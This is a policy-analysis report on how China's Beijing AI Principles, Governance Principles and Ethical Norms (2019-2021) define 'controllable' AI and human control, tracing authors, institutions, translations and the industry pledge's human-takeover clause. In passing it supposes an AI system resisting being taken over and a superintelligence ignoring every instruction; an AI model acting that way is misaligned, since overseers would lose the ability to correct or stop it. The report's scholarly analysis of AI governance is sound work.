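# Human control and human primacy in China's AI ethics principles, 2019 to 2021

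## What are the three documents, and who wrote them?

Between May 2019 and September 2021, Chinese expert bodies published three general statements of ethics for artificial intelligence (AI): the Beijing AI Principles, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, and the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. Each includes a commitment to make AI controllable. The Ethical Norms went furthest, asking that AI remain under human control at all times. The meaning of "control" there is less clear than the wording suggests, and understanding it depends partly on knowing who wrote the document, which institutions they worked for, and what the Chinese government had already asked for.

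### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's chief administrative body, had set out the government's requests in a national strategy, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, links the new attention to AI partly to a match of the board game Go in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Over 280 million people in China watched live, and two government insiders later spoke of a "Sputnik moment".

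The plan is mainly a programme for growth. The State Council wants China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan also sets targets for the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws and norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI security, and a fuller system by 2030.

Control comes up in a passage on risk. The State Council warns there that AI may disrupt employment, strain legal and social theories, violate privacy and complicate international relations, with effects on economic security and social stability. Its answer, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is to take precautions that "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". A later passage on supervision has the same ring: officials should watch the effect on jobs in the near term and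 on social ethics in the long term, so that AI development stays "secure and controllable". (The Chinese word 安全, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so translators render it now one way and now the other, or as "safe/secure".)

These passages call for the development of AI, a national undertaking, to be controllable, and the dangers they describe are mostly social. One exception is "robot alienation", which the State Council lists among the international problems that China should help to study but does not define.

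### The Beijing AI Principles

"Beijing" in the title of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) refers to the city and the institutes there that produced the text, not to the Chinese government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, led the release on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles the same day. Xinhua, in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members. New America, in its *Translation* (2019) of the later Governance Principles, dates the release to 28 May, but Xinhua had already reported it on 26 May.

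The text still has ties to the government. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government established BAAI in November 2018, with backing from universities and from companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018) reports that the minister and the mayor both attended the unveiling. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, also counts the ministry as a backer of the principles themselves, but the published list of endorsers includes universities, research institutes and the industry alliance, and no ministry.

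The fifteen principles fall into three groups: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Eight are one sentence long, and none is longer than three. The clause on controllability is in the research group, under the heading "Control Risks". Under the last heading, "Long-term Planning", the drafters encourage research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which was unusual for an ethics code in 2019. Gal thought this long-term outlook was unique among the world's AI principles at the time.

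The lead drafter was Yi Zeng (曾毅, Zeng Yi in Chinese order), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Zeng also headed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and safety, which is probably why Xinhua called Zeng "BAAI director". BAAI's dean was the Peking University computer scientist Huang Tiejun. Universities and companies also took part in a deliberation led by BAAI, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS also credits Zeng with a leading part in drafting several of the country's main texts on AI ethics. Zeng's international posts include UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, from 2020, and the United Nations advisory body on AI, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*.

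### The expert committee and the Governance Principles

The second text came from a body closer to the state. In its 2017 plan, the State Council had ordered the creation of an office within the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan and a committee to advise on strategy. Murphy records in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* that the ministry launched both on 15 November 2017. Fifteen ministries and commissions sent representatives to the office. The advisory committee had 27 members, most of them senior scientists, and focused on AI development.

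In early 2019, the office created a separate body for ethics, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which issued *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Governance Principles. English sources also call it the "Governance Committee" or "Specialist Committee". According to the official preface to the Governance Principles, the committee's purpose is to research the legal, ethical and social questions of AI and to promote global governance. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates the committee to February 2019, while New America says March. The earlier date may come from the office's annual work conference, held on 15 February that year.

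New America lists seven committee members as of June 2019. The chair was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Xue had also sat on the 27-member strategy committee, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) still identifies Xue as chair. The other academics were Huang Tiejun, Yi Zeng, Li Renhan of Shanghai University and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial recognition software, came from business. A company that sells surveillance technology therefore had a member on the committee that wrote the clauses on privacy and control. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who was not a member, reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting.

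Two of the seven, Zeng and Huang, held posts at BAAI, the institute behind the Beijing AI Principles. The two 2019 texts may agree partly because the same few people worked on both, so it would be a mistake to count their agreement as two separate institutions reaching the same view.

The committee published the Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing text. The preface calls them the committee's main task for the year and describes an online call for suggestions, repeated expert discussion and wider consultation. There are eight, and each is a short paragraph:

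- harmony and friendliness
- fairness and justice
- inclusivity and sharing
- respect for privacy
- safety/security and controllability
- shared responsibility
- open collaboration
- agile governance

The fifth principle clearly draws on the 2017 plan. The committee ended it with the ability to assess and control AI security, which the State Council had set as a target for 2025. In October 2019, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the committee and its principles among the steps the ministry had taken to carry out the plan, Huanqiu reported in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019).

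In the same weeks, on 31 May 2019, an industry alliance issued a rival text, a draft pledge by companies on self-discipline in AI. Its sponsors had ties to a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

### The Ethical Norms

Two years later, on 25 September 2021, the expert committee issued the Ethical Norms. China's Ministry of Science and Technology posted the full text on its website the next day, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The committee said the new document was meant to implement the 2017 plan and spell out the Governance Principles in detail.

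It is much the longest and most formal of the three, with 25 articles in six chapters. Article 3 holds six basic norms:

- advance human welfare
- promote fairness and justice
- protect privacy and security
- ensure controllability and trustworthiness
- strengthen accountability
- improve ethical literacy

The fourth basic norm includes the demand for constant human control. Articles 5 to 22 then set out eighteen specific norms, grouped by the kind of work people do with AI: five for management, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use. Under Article 2, management includes strategic planning and the making of policies, regulations and technical standards, so the committee was addressing officials as well as engineers and firms. Under Article 7, managers must respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and must not use power improperly against people's lawful interests.

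The ministry's introduction describes special research, drafting sessions and a round of consultation. It also says that the drafters took into account public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. It does not list loss of control over AI among these concerns, but the list is illustrative, so the omission proves little.

### What formal weight the texts carry

All three documents are soft law, meaning official or semi-official guidance with no penalties attached, but they differ in how close they are to the state. The Beijing AI Principles use the label "initiative" and have the standing of a joint declaration by the institutes that endorsed them. The Governance Principles bear the name of a committee that works under a ministry. In 2021, before the Ethical Norms came out, MERICS judged the Governance Principles the "most official formulation" of China's approach to AI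 ethics so far, but they are still the advice of an expert committee that has no power to make law.

The Ethical Norms are written like a regulation, with numbered articles, a clause that gives the committee the right to interpret them, and another that puts them into effect on the day of publication. Article 20 strictly forbids the use of AI to endanger national security. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, points out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment. Article 24 only permits government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, compared three Chinese approaches to AI governance and found the science ministry's the lightest, because it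 relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

The 2017 plan outranks all three documents. The State Council sent it to every province and ministry with an instruction to implement it, and China Justice Observer's entry on *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) classes it as government policy, valid nationwide. But Roberts and colleagues think it works less as a central directive than as a "wish list" that local governments and companies have strong incentives to fulfil. An ethics text two steps below such a plan can signal what officials want but cannot by itself oblige anyone to do it.

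### One sentence, several meanings

None of the three documents has a glossary, so this report defines a few terms here. Human control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that a system no longer follows human aims, or that people can no longer oversee or stop it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The Beijing AI Principles mention AGI and superintelligence by name, while the Governance Principles refer more vaguely to "more advanced" AI in the future.

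A sentence such as "people must be able to stop an AI system at any time" can mean different things to different readers. A consumer lawyer would read it as a promise that customers may leave an automated service when they like, which a missing exit button would breach. An engineer would read it as a design goal, which a factory robot fails to meet if it keeps moving after the operator has pressed stop. Someone worried about superintelligence would read it as a warning about a system capable enough to keep people from switching it off. Chinese officials also use "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, which adds to the ambiguity.

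At the launch of the Governance Principles, Xue Lan raised the issues of data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and risks, and misuse such as deepfake videos in comments to China Daily (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). Li Renhan told the newspaper that AI is "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", yet his committee had just endorsed a principle that calls for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI.

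## What does "controllable" mean in Chinese technology policy?

Chinese officials wrote "controllable" into rules on buying computers almost five years before the Beijing AI Principles appeared. The word has since picked up other uses, and can mean that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers (technological sovereignty), that a product works as it should, or that a person can step in and stop a running machine. Like the English word, the Chinese word doesn't specify who is in control, so readers have to infer this from context.

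### Technological sovereignty

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission, then the country's bank supervisor, issued guidance on the use of "secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) information technology in banks. Three other government bodies also signed it. According to *中国加强银行IT监管*, a briefing by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, one of them was the Ministry of Science and Technology, which would later host the expert committee. A detailed guide followed on 26 December. Its requirements included filing source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015).

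Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at the same firm, set out what "secure and controllable" meant in the guide. Technology qualified if a bank could use it and still keep certain risks in check. Buying technology must not leave the bank unable to identify, monitor and control technical problems. Outsourcing must not cause it to lose skills, suffer interruptions or leak information. And the bank must not be left without repairs or upgrades because a supplier had dropped out or held the intellectual property. The regulators divided bank equipment into ten categories and more than sixty sub-categories, from operating systems to cash machines, and wanted secure and controllable technology to reach a 75% share by the end of 2019. The concern throughout was dependence on suppliers, not machines making their own decisions.

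From the start, readers of the guide disagreed about whether "controllable" meant "Chinese-made". Chen and colleagues report that some treated the two as equivalent, while others thought a foreign firm could qualify by sharing its intellectual property, entering a joint venture or opening a research centre in China. The lawyers themselves thought the regulators had not yet fixed the criteria. The 75% target would exclude foreign companies from the market "almost without exception", according to *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, a notice from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. US President Barack Obama raised the matter with Xi Jinping. The regulators suspended the guide in April 2015. An internet regulator official explained that parts of it were out of line with national principles, according to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*,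 a notice from USITO, a trade association for foreign technology firms. Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a later plan to bring the rules back.

Officials also use a companion phrase, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), usually translated as "indigenous and controllable". Xi used both phrases on 9 October 2016, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He called for an "indigenous and controllable replacement plan" and a "secure and controllable information technology system", in the wording of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *General Secretary Xi in His Own Words* (2020). The replacement was meant to protect critical information infrastructure, according to USITO's *Xi Gives Speech on Cyber Power Strategy*.

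The phrases overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. In April 2016 Xi distinguished technology that China could import, provided it was secure and controllable, from core technology that it had to develop itself. Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) likewise describes Xi as willing to adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable". So 安全可控 could be a condition on imports, while 自主可控 was a programme for replacing them. Foreign business chambers still called the "secure and controllable" rules vague and discriminatory, according to Dawn's *Xi says China must speed up plans for domestic network technology*.

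The word 自主 can mislead English readers because it is the usual word both for a machine that acts by itself and for a country that does without others. In the Chinese text of the 2017 AI development plan, the State Council uses it for "autonomous unmanned systems" and for China's own self-driving platform. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) says that in the phrase for home-grown innovation, the word is typically translated as "indigenous" and sometimes as "independent". But when Xi used 自主可控 to describe AI chips and software in April 2025, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translated it as "autonomously controllable", and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* as "self-controlled". Out of context, either translation could seem to describe AI that controls itself, which is close to the opposite of human control. Lingua Sinica explains that Xi was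 asking for independence from foreign suppliers. That has become a key objective for the whole AI industry since the United States restricted exports of advanced technology to China, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*.

### Engineering quality

On 17 September 2018 China issued a national standard, GB/T 36630, for judging how "secure and controllable" an information technology product is. Separate parts cover general-purpose computers and office software. They took effect on 1 April 2019, less than two months before BAAI released its principles. Evaluators assess products against a list of indicators, which suppliers can also consult. In this standard, controllability is a property of the product and a matter of degree, though the buyer's independence from the supplier is presumably still part of the reason for measuring it.

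The industry alliance's draft pledge of May 2019 treated controllability more as an engineering matter. Under Article 5, headed "secure/safe and controllable" in New America's translation, signatories would keep their systems running safely, reliably and controllably throughout their working life. They would also keep improving the systems' maturity, robustness (how well they cope with unexpected conditions) and resistance to tampering. Article 6 adds that people should be able to trace and verify a system's decisions. In Article 11 the alliance asks members to make controllability easier to measure.

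The words around "controllable" are a weaker guide to its meaning than they look. The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, published in July 2021 by CESI, a standards institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, uses "safe, reliable, and controllable" in discussing data security, with the stated aim of preventing abuse by criminals. A reliable product could still be open to that abuse. Drafters also do not always treat the words as separate requirements. The expert committee's June 2019 announcement of the Governance Principles uses "safe, controllable and reliable" in its introduction and "safe, reliable and controllable" in its preamble, which looks more like a stock phrase than a set of technical tests.

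### The power to intervene

Article 5 of the industry pledge ends by using control in a different sense. Signatories must ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, so as to avoid the effects of a "loss of system control". Here a person controls a system in operation, and the danger is the system's own behaviour. The drafters may have been thinking only of ordinary cases, such as a driver taking the wheel when self-driving software fails, which would satisfy the article. But the wording also covers a machine that resists being taken over, which would breach it.

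Top government officials now also speak of human control, though less concretely. In April 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that AI must stay safe and controllable, with stronger regulation so that it always serves humanity and remains under humanity's control, according to the State Council's English website. He did not say who would exercise that control on humanity's behalf. In the same remarks he separately urged the AI sector to become self-reliant so that it could withstand outside pressure.

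The State Council's 2017 plan lists "human in the loop" systems (DigiChina's translation) as a research topic under hybrid intelligence, where the goal is combined human-machine systems that approach or exceed human levels of learning and thinking. The human is there to improve the system's performance, so a human role does not by itself show concern about control.

### Safety or security?

"Controllable" usually appears with *anquan*, a word that means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that *anquan* can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the control of politically sensitive content. The "safety/security evaluations" that regulators began to require of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes after 2021 were mostly of the last kind, meant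 to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights.

Translators have handled 安全, which can mean safety or security, in different ways. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear and picks one word where the context settles it. New America used "secure/safe" for the industry pledge. The translation of the 2017 plan hosted by DigiChina uses a single word each time. It renders the State Council's phrase 安全监管 as "safety supervision" where the topic is robot alienation and as "security supervision" in the heading of the passage on oversight. An English reader would suppose that the government planned two different things. The English words are therefore not evidence of whether officials feared accidents or adversaries.

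Chinese specialists sometimes join the ideas on purpose. In 2021 a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal ran a series on strategy for the *anquan* and indigenous controllability (自主可控) of new-generation AI. One contribution, by Gao Lei and colleagues, set goals for China's core AI hardware and software for 2025 and 2035.

### Did leaders mean sovereign control?

For years, senior Party leaders had spoken of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan argues that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. Sheehan makes this argument about the years before Chinese policy documents began to mention human control, in a single sentence that does not go through the speeches.

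The history of the purchasing rules supports this reading, as does part of the 2017 plan. Neither concerns an operator's control of a machine. In a single sentence of the plan, the State Council called for China to lead in theory, occupy the commanding heights of technology and keep applications "secure and controllable". The plan's passage on supervision opens with research into how AI affects national security and state secrets. The plan also set a 2025 target for the ability to "control" AI security, using the Chinese word 管控 (*guankong*), which means management by an authority.

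Other parts of the plan don't fit this reading well. The dangers mentioned before "safe, reliable, and controllable" are again mostly social. In the passage on supervision, the State Council also asks for oversight of algorithm design and for methods of testing how complex, uncertain and explainable AI products are, in DigiChina's translation. These are matters of technical safety in the ordinary sense. The phrase 自主可控 does not occur in the plan. The State Council does not use the word "controllable" when it regrets that China lags in core algorithms and high-end chips, which is where dependence on foreigners would naturally come up.

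Xi's speech to the Politburo on 31 October 2018 follows the same pattern. He said China must keep core AI technologies firmly "in our own hands", without using the word "controllable". He used it much later, when he told officials to prevent potential risks, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", in New America's translation of Xinhua's account. His next sentence was about research on legal, ethical and social issues.

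Sheehan seems right that leaders were not talking about machines that escape their operators. But "sovereign control" can mean either independence from foreign suppliers or the state's authority over how a technology develops at home, and the 2017 plan and the 2018 speech support the domestic reading much better. Officials do not keep the two meanings strictly separate, though, which counts in Sheehan's favour. In September 2025, for example, Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, urged less reliance on imported chips and software frameworks while outlining measures for AI security governance, according to MLex's *China calls for independence in AI chips, frameworks amid US curbs* (2025).

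### How to tell which sense is meant

The meanings of "controllable" can be distinguished by asking who holds the control, over what, and against which threat. When a Chinese buyer wants to be free of a foreign supplier, the word refers to technological sovereignty. When a manufacturer must show that a product will not fail or give way to tampering, it refers to engineering quality. When a person must be able to halt a system because of what it might do, it refers to the power to intervene. Sometimes a policy does not specify any of the three, as in August 2025, when the State Council listed 安全可控 among the guiding principles of its "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy.

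In one sentence of his speech of 25 April 2025, Xi called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical criteria, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked officials to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", in CSET's translation. Lawmaking and early-warning systems are the work of government, so the control here belongs to the state, and it covers AI as a whole rather than a particular product or model. Xi had just spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" without naming any. He is unlikely to have meant dependence on foreign suppliers, because he had already dealt with chips and basic software earlier in the speech, under 自主可控. "Controllability" here therefore probably means the state's authority over a risky technology. The risks Xi had in mind could include a system that slips out of human control, since emergency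 response would be a reasonable precaution against it, but they could also include a wave of fraud or a failure in the power grid.

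## What did the two 2019 documents say about control?

The Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles both call for more controllable AI systems and for research into the dangers of more advanced AI. But neither says who should be able to override or stop a system, even when it goes wrong, and neither requires developers to make such intervention possible. The industry alliance's pledge did include such a requirement, though only in draft.

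### The Beijing AI Principles

The second of the fifteen principles in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, "For Humanity", does not clearly require human control over machines. Under this principle, research and development should serve humanity, and developers should sufficiently respect people's "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". Respect for autonomy could imply some control. If people are entitled to run their own lives, then presumably a machine should not make important decisions for them against their will, and they would need some way to overrule it. But the document does not explain what it means by autonomy. A hospital could respect it by letting patients refuse a computer's diagnosis, and an advertising firm by not manipulating its customers, without either giving anyone a way to switch the system off.

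The last sentence of the principle is garbled in English (AI should not be "used to against, utilize or harm human beings"), but the drafters presumably meant that nobody should use AI to target, exploit or harm people. That does not cover harm an AI system does without anyone intending it, which is when people would most need a way to override the system.

The word "controllability" appears only under "Control Risks", which calls for "continuous efforts" to improve the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems, so as to protect the data, the system itself and the environment around it, which presumably includes people. Of the senses that "controllable" has in Chinese policy, engineering quality fits best, since the other items in the list are qualities of a good product.

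A request for improvement also sets no minimum. Suppose a delivery robot takes ten seconds to respond to a stop command, and next year's model takes five. The manufacturer has improved controllability, as requested, but it would also have done so by cutting the response time from ten minutes to five minutes. A power to stop the robot would need a standard that the robot can fail, and somebody entitled to insist on it. BAAI did not tighten the wording later that year. The English text of its *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) that a German data-protection journal reprinted in October differs from the other English version in a few phrases, but the sentence on controllability is identical.

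Two neighbouring principles help people to understand a system but do not let them interrupt it. Under "Be Ethical", developers should make systems more predictable, traceable and auditable, which mostly helps investigators to work out afterwards what happened. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", users should know enough to make a system "operate according to its design". This does describe a person directing a machine, but the duty falls on the user and the standard is the system's design, so the principle does not help a user who finds that a system working as designed is doing harm.

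"Informed-consent" is more concrete. It calls for people with a stake in an AI system to be able to give informed consent to its effects on their rights and interests, and for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" to protect users when something unexpected happens. It does not specify whether users or providers do the revoking. A user could withdraw personal data and leave the service, but the system would keep running for everyone else. A provider could withdraw a faulty service altogether, which would be much closer to a power to stop the system.

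The first reading is more likely. It fits the heading, because people who can give consent should be able to withdraw it, and it fits the stated purpose of protecting "users' own rights and interests". Even on the second reading, the sentence covers only users. A pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car is not a user of the car, and would have no right under this sentence to have it stopped.

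"Harmony and Cooperation" is about relations between institutions. It calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race" and partly to jointly handle the effects of AI under a philosophy of "optimizing symbiosis". Xinhua's report on the launch also highlighted the call for cross-border cooperation.

A race could weaken human control, because a developer who fears falling behind has a reason to cut testing short, and an army may put a weapon into service before its officers can supervise it properly. But the drafters do not make this argument or explain what makes a race malicious. They could have meant an arms race, commercial competition or rivalry between states. In each case, the remedy is for institutions to restrain one another, which would not give an operator any more power over a machine.

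Only the last principle, "Long-term Planning", names AGI and superintelligence. Under it, research on the potential risks "should be encouraged" and "strategic designs should be considered" to keep AI beneficial. These verbs are weak. A laboratory that ignored the risks would break no rule, and nothing in the principle would make it slow down or report what it was building. The list of technologies also begins with "Augmented Intelligence", which usually refers to AI that extends human abilities, so the principle covers more than machines that might rival people.

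They also don't name any risk. The sentence could refer to mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few firms as easily as to loss of control, though readers worried about loss of control will naturally assume it means that. The goal is that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature", which is different from human control. A superintelligence that managed the economy well but ignored every instruction might count as beneficial, while a system that obeyed a dictator would be under human control without being beneficial.

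Another principle, "Adaptation and Moderation", may help explain the caution. Under it, governance measures should match the state of AI's development, partly to avoid hindering its proper use. In 2019, this would have meant studying superintelligence first and making rules for it later.

Still, leading universities and state research institutes had endorsed a text that treated the risks of superintelligence as a proper subject for research. A Chinese scientist who wanted to work on the problem could now cite it.

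### The Governance Principles in Chinese and English

The expert committee wrote the Governance Principles in Chinese, and two English versions date from the day of release. One is New America's translation. The other, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), appeared on China Daily's website under a different English name for the same committee, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The differences are mostly small, but several are in the wording about control and future risk.

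| Principle | Chinese text | Close translation | American version | Committee's English version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 可监督 | able to be supervised | "supervisability" | "easier to audit and monitor" |
| V | 高度关注……安全 | pay close attention to safety/security | "pay close attention to the safety/security" | "AI safety … should be ensured" |
| V | 管控能力 | capacity to manage and control | "management capabilities" | "control capacities" |
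| VIII | 未来更高级人工智能 | more advanced AI of the future | "increasingly advanced AI" | "higher level of AI in the future" |
| VIII | 有利于人类 | beneficial to humanity | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

Principle I, on harmony and friendliness, comes closest to the Beijing drafters' "For Humanity". The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee wants AI to improve common well-being, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines. It also asks developers to respect 人类权益, the rights and interests of humankind. Both English versions translate this as "human rights", for which the ordinary Chinese term is 人权. 人类权益 is broader and vaguer, and does not specify who makes decisions. None of the eight principles mentions autonomy.

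In both the Chinese and English versions of Principle I, the threats again come from what people do with AI. The committee asks people to avoid misuse (误用) and to prohibit abuse and malicious use (滥用、恶用), so it treats carelessness more gently than wrongdoing. New America's translation keeps this distinction. The committee's own English version loses it and sounds fiercer, saying that AI developers should "prevent misuse, abuse and evil use of AI technology by all means".

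Principle IV gives individuals a right to know and a right to choose, as part of protecting their privacy. It also calls for better mechanisms for withdrawing permission to use personal data. The Beijing AI Principles mention services as well as data in this context, but Principle IV mentions only data, so a person could withdraw permission to use their data without any stated right to leave the service.

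Principle V also treats controllability as something to improve. AI systems should continuously become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, though the committee sets no deadline. Supervision is the closest the committee comes to human control, but someone who supervises a system may be able only to see what it is doing, not to correct or stop it. The committee does not mention correction, and its English version says "easier to audit and monitor", which makes watching the more natural reading.

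The end of Principle V is the passage most likely to mislead an English reader. The National Governance Committee's English version calls for "AI safety assessment and control capacities", which could suggest that people should be able to control AI. The Chinese word for "control" here is 管控, the term for management by an authority used in the 2017 plan, and what the authority manages is AI safety/security. Earlier in the same principle, the controllability of a system is a different word, 可控性. New America's translation, "management capabilities", is less misleading. The committee's English also promises to ensure safety/security, while the Chinese calls only for close attention to it.

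Principle V also raises a technical difficulty that the committee does not address. It calls for systems with more robustness and more 抗干扰性, which New America translates as "tamper-resistance" and the committee as "anti-interference performance". In engineering, the Chinese term usually describes a device's ability to keep working despite disturbances such as electrical noise. On either translation, the system should be hard to disrupt, but an operator who tries to halt it is also disrupting it. Engineers can build a system that obeys authorised commands and resists all others, and then somebody has to decide who is authorised. The Beijing AI Principles also call for both robustness and controllability, and do not address this question either.

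### How official did future risk become?

Most of Principle VIII, "agile governance", is about managing AI as it develops. The committee wants people to respect the laws of AI's development, to find and resolve risks promptly, and to keep improving technical methods and management. (The committee's English has them "constantly upgrading the intelligence level of the technologies", which sounds like a plan to make AI smarter. The Chinese phrase, 智能化技术手段, appears to mean the smart technical tools that people use to govern AI.)

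The committee also calls for continued research into the potential risks of "more advanced AI of the future", and for anticipating those risks, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. New America's translation has "increasingly advanced AI", which suggests gradual progress, and applies "future" to the risks instead of the AI. In the Chinese, the risks come from AI that does not exist yet. The committee does not say how advanced this AI would be, so it could mean superintelligence or a somewhat better version of the facial recognition that Megvii was already selling.

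The committee must have known the more specific terms, since two of its members, Zeng and Huang, also held posts at BAAI. The other members may have thought AGI too speculative for an official document, or the seven members may have found a vaguer phrase easier to agree on. There is no public record of the discussion that would settle the question.

The end of the sentence also differs between versions. In the Chinese copy on Sun Yat-sen University's website, AI benefits "humanity" (人类), while in New America's translation it benefits "society". The translators may have worked from a slightly different Chinese text. "Humanity" fits better with a worry about the fate of the species and "society" with a worry about social order, but one noun is too little evidence for either reading, especially since the committee's own English version uses "human society".

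In some respects Principle VIII is firmer than the Beijing clause. The committee tells people to carry out the research, while the Beijing clause only encourages it. The committee's English version says such research is "required". But Principle VIII does not say who should do it. The preamble addresses all parties involved in AI development, so the instruction applies to all of them, and no particular ministry or company has to act on it.

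Part of the sentence in Principle VIII had a precedent in Xi Jinping's Politburo speech of October 2018. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the state think tank CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the retailer JD.com, quotes him asking officials to "strengthen our judgment of the potential risks" of AI development. So by June 2019 it was already official policy to study those risks. Principle VIII added the more advanced AI of the future, which was probably the contribution of members like Zeng who had worked on the Beijing text.

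That made future AI an official topic, since the committee answered to an office within the science ministry. Liu (2019), the CGTN report on the launch, describes the principles as a basis for future legislation. It also quotes Zeng calling for "strategic research to predict the future regarding where are they going". "They" might be AI systems, but Zeng's next remark was about Beijing and Shanghai becoming pilot zones for AI innovation, so he may have meant the industry. The experts Zhang cited in China Daily described the purpose of the principles as the "safe, controllable and responsible use" of AI. They were talking about how people use the technology, not whether a future system might escape its users' control.

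### The draft Joint Pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline came out six days after the Beijing AI Principles. A different alliance endorsed the Beijing text, though Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to both alliances. According to New America, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the group that launched the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in October 2017.

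Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, trace the alliance to four central government bodies, including the science ministry, so the pledge was not purely the work of a competing ministry. Nor did it represent only business. Of the 567 members that Luong and Arnold found on the alliance's list, 511 were companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the top tier.

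In New America's translation, Article 5 requires signatories to "ensure" that humans can promptly take over a system, while the Beijing principles and the expert committee's principles ask only for improvements in controllability. A company whose system humans could not take over would therefore breach its commitment, even if the system was more controllable than the previous year's.

The two sets of principles are general texts, and details could reasonably be left to later rules. The Beijing principles do call for more specific guidelines for particular fields. But the pledge is about as general and asks for human takeover in a single sentence, so the other two texts had room to do the same. It may be that nobody proposed it, which would suggest that loss of control was not the drafters' main concern when they wrote "controllable".

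Article 5 does not specify which humans should be able to take over. It could be the operator, the manufacturer or the police. It also refers to taking over rather than stopping the system, which assumes that a person can do the machine's job. A person can drive a car, but nobody can take over from a program that makes thousands of trades a second, so the only useful power there is to halt it. Taking over might also be impossible with a system far more capable than its operators.

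The alliance's membership suggests that the drafters had ordinary product failures in mind. Luong and Arnold classed 158 of the member companies as focused on AI, not counting diversified companies such as Baidu and Huawei. Of these 158, 12% mainly made service robots, while only 2% worked on general-purpose AI tools and frameworks. Human takeover is a sensible requirement for a hotel robot, even without a theory about superintelligence.

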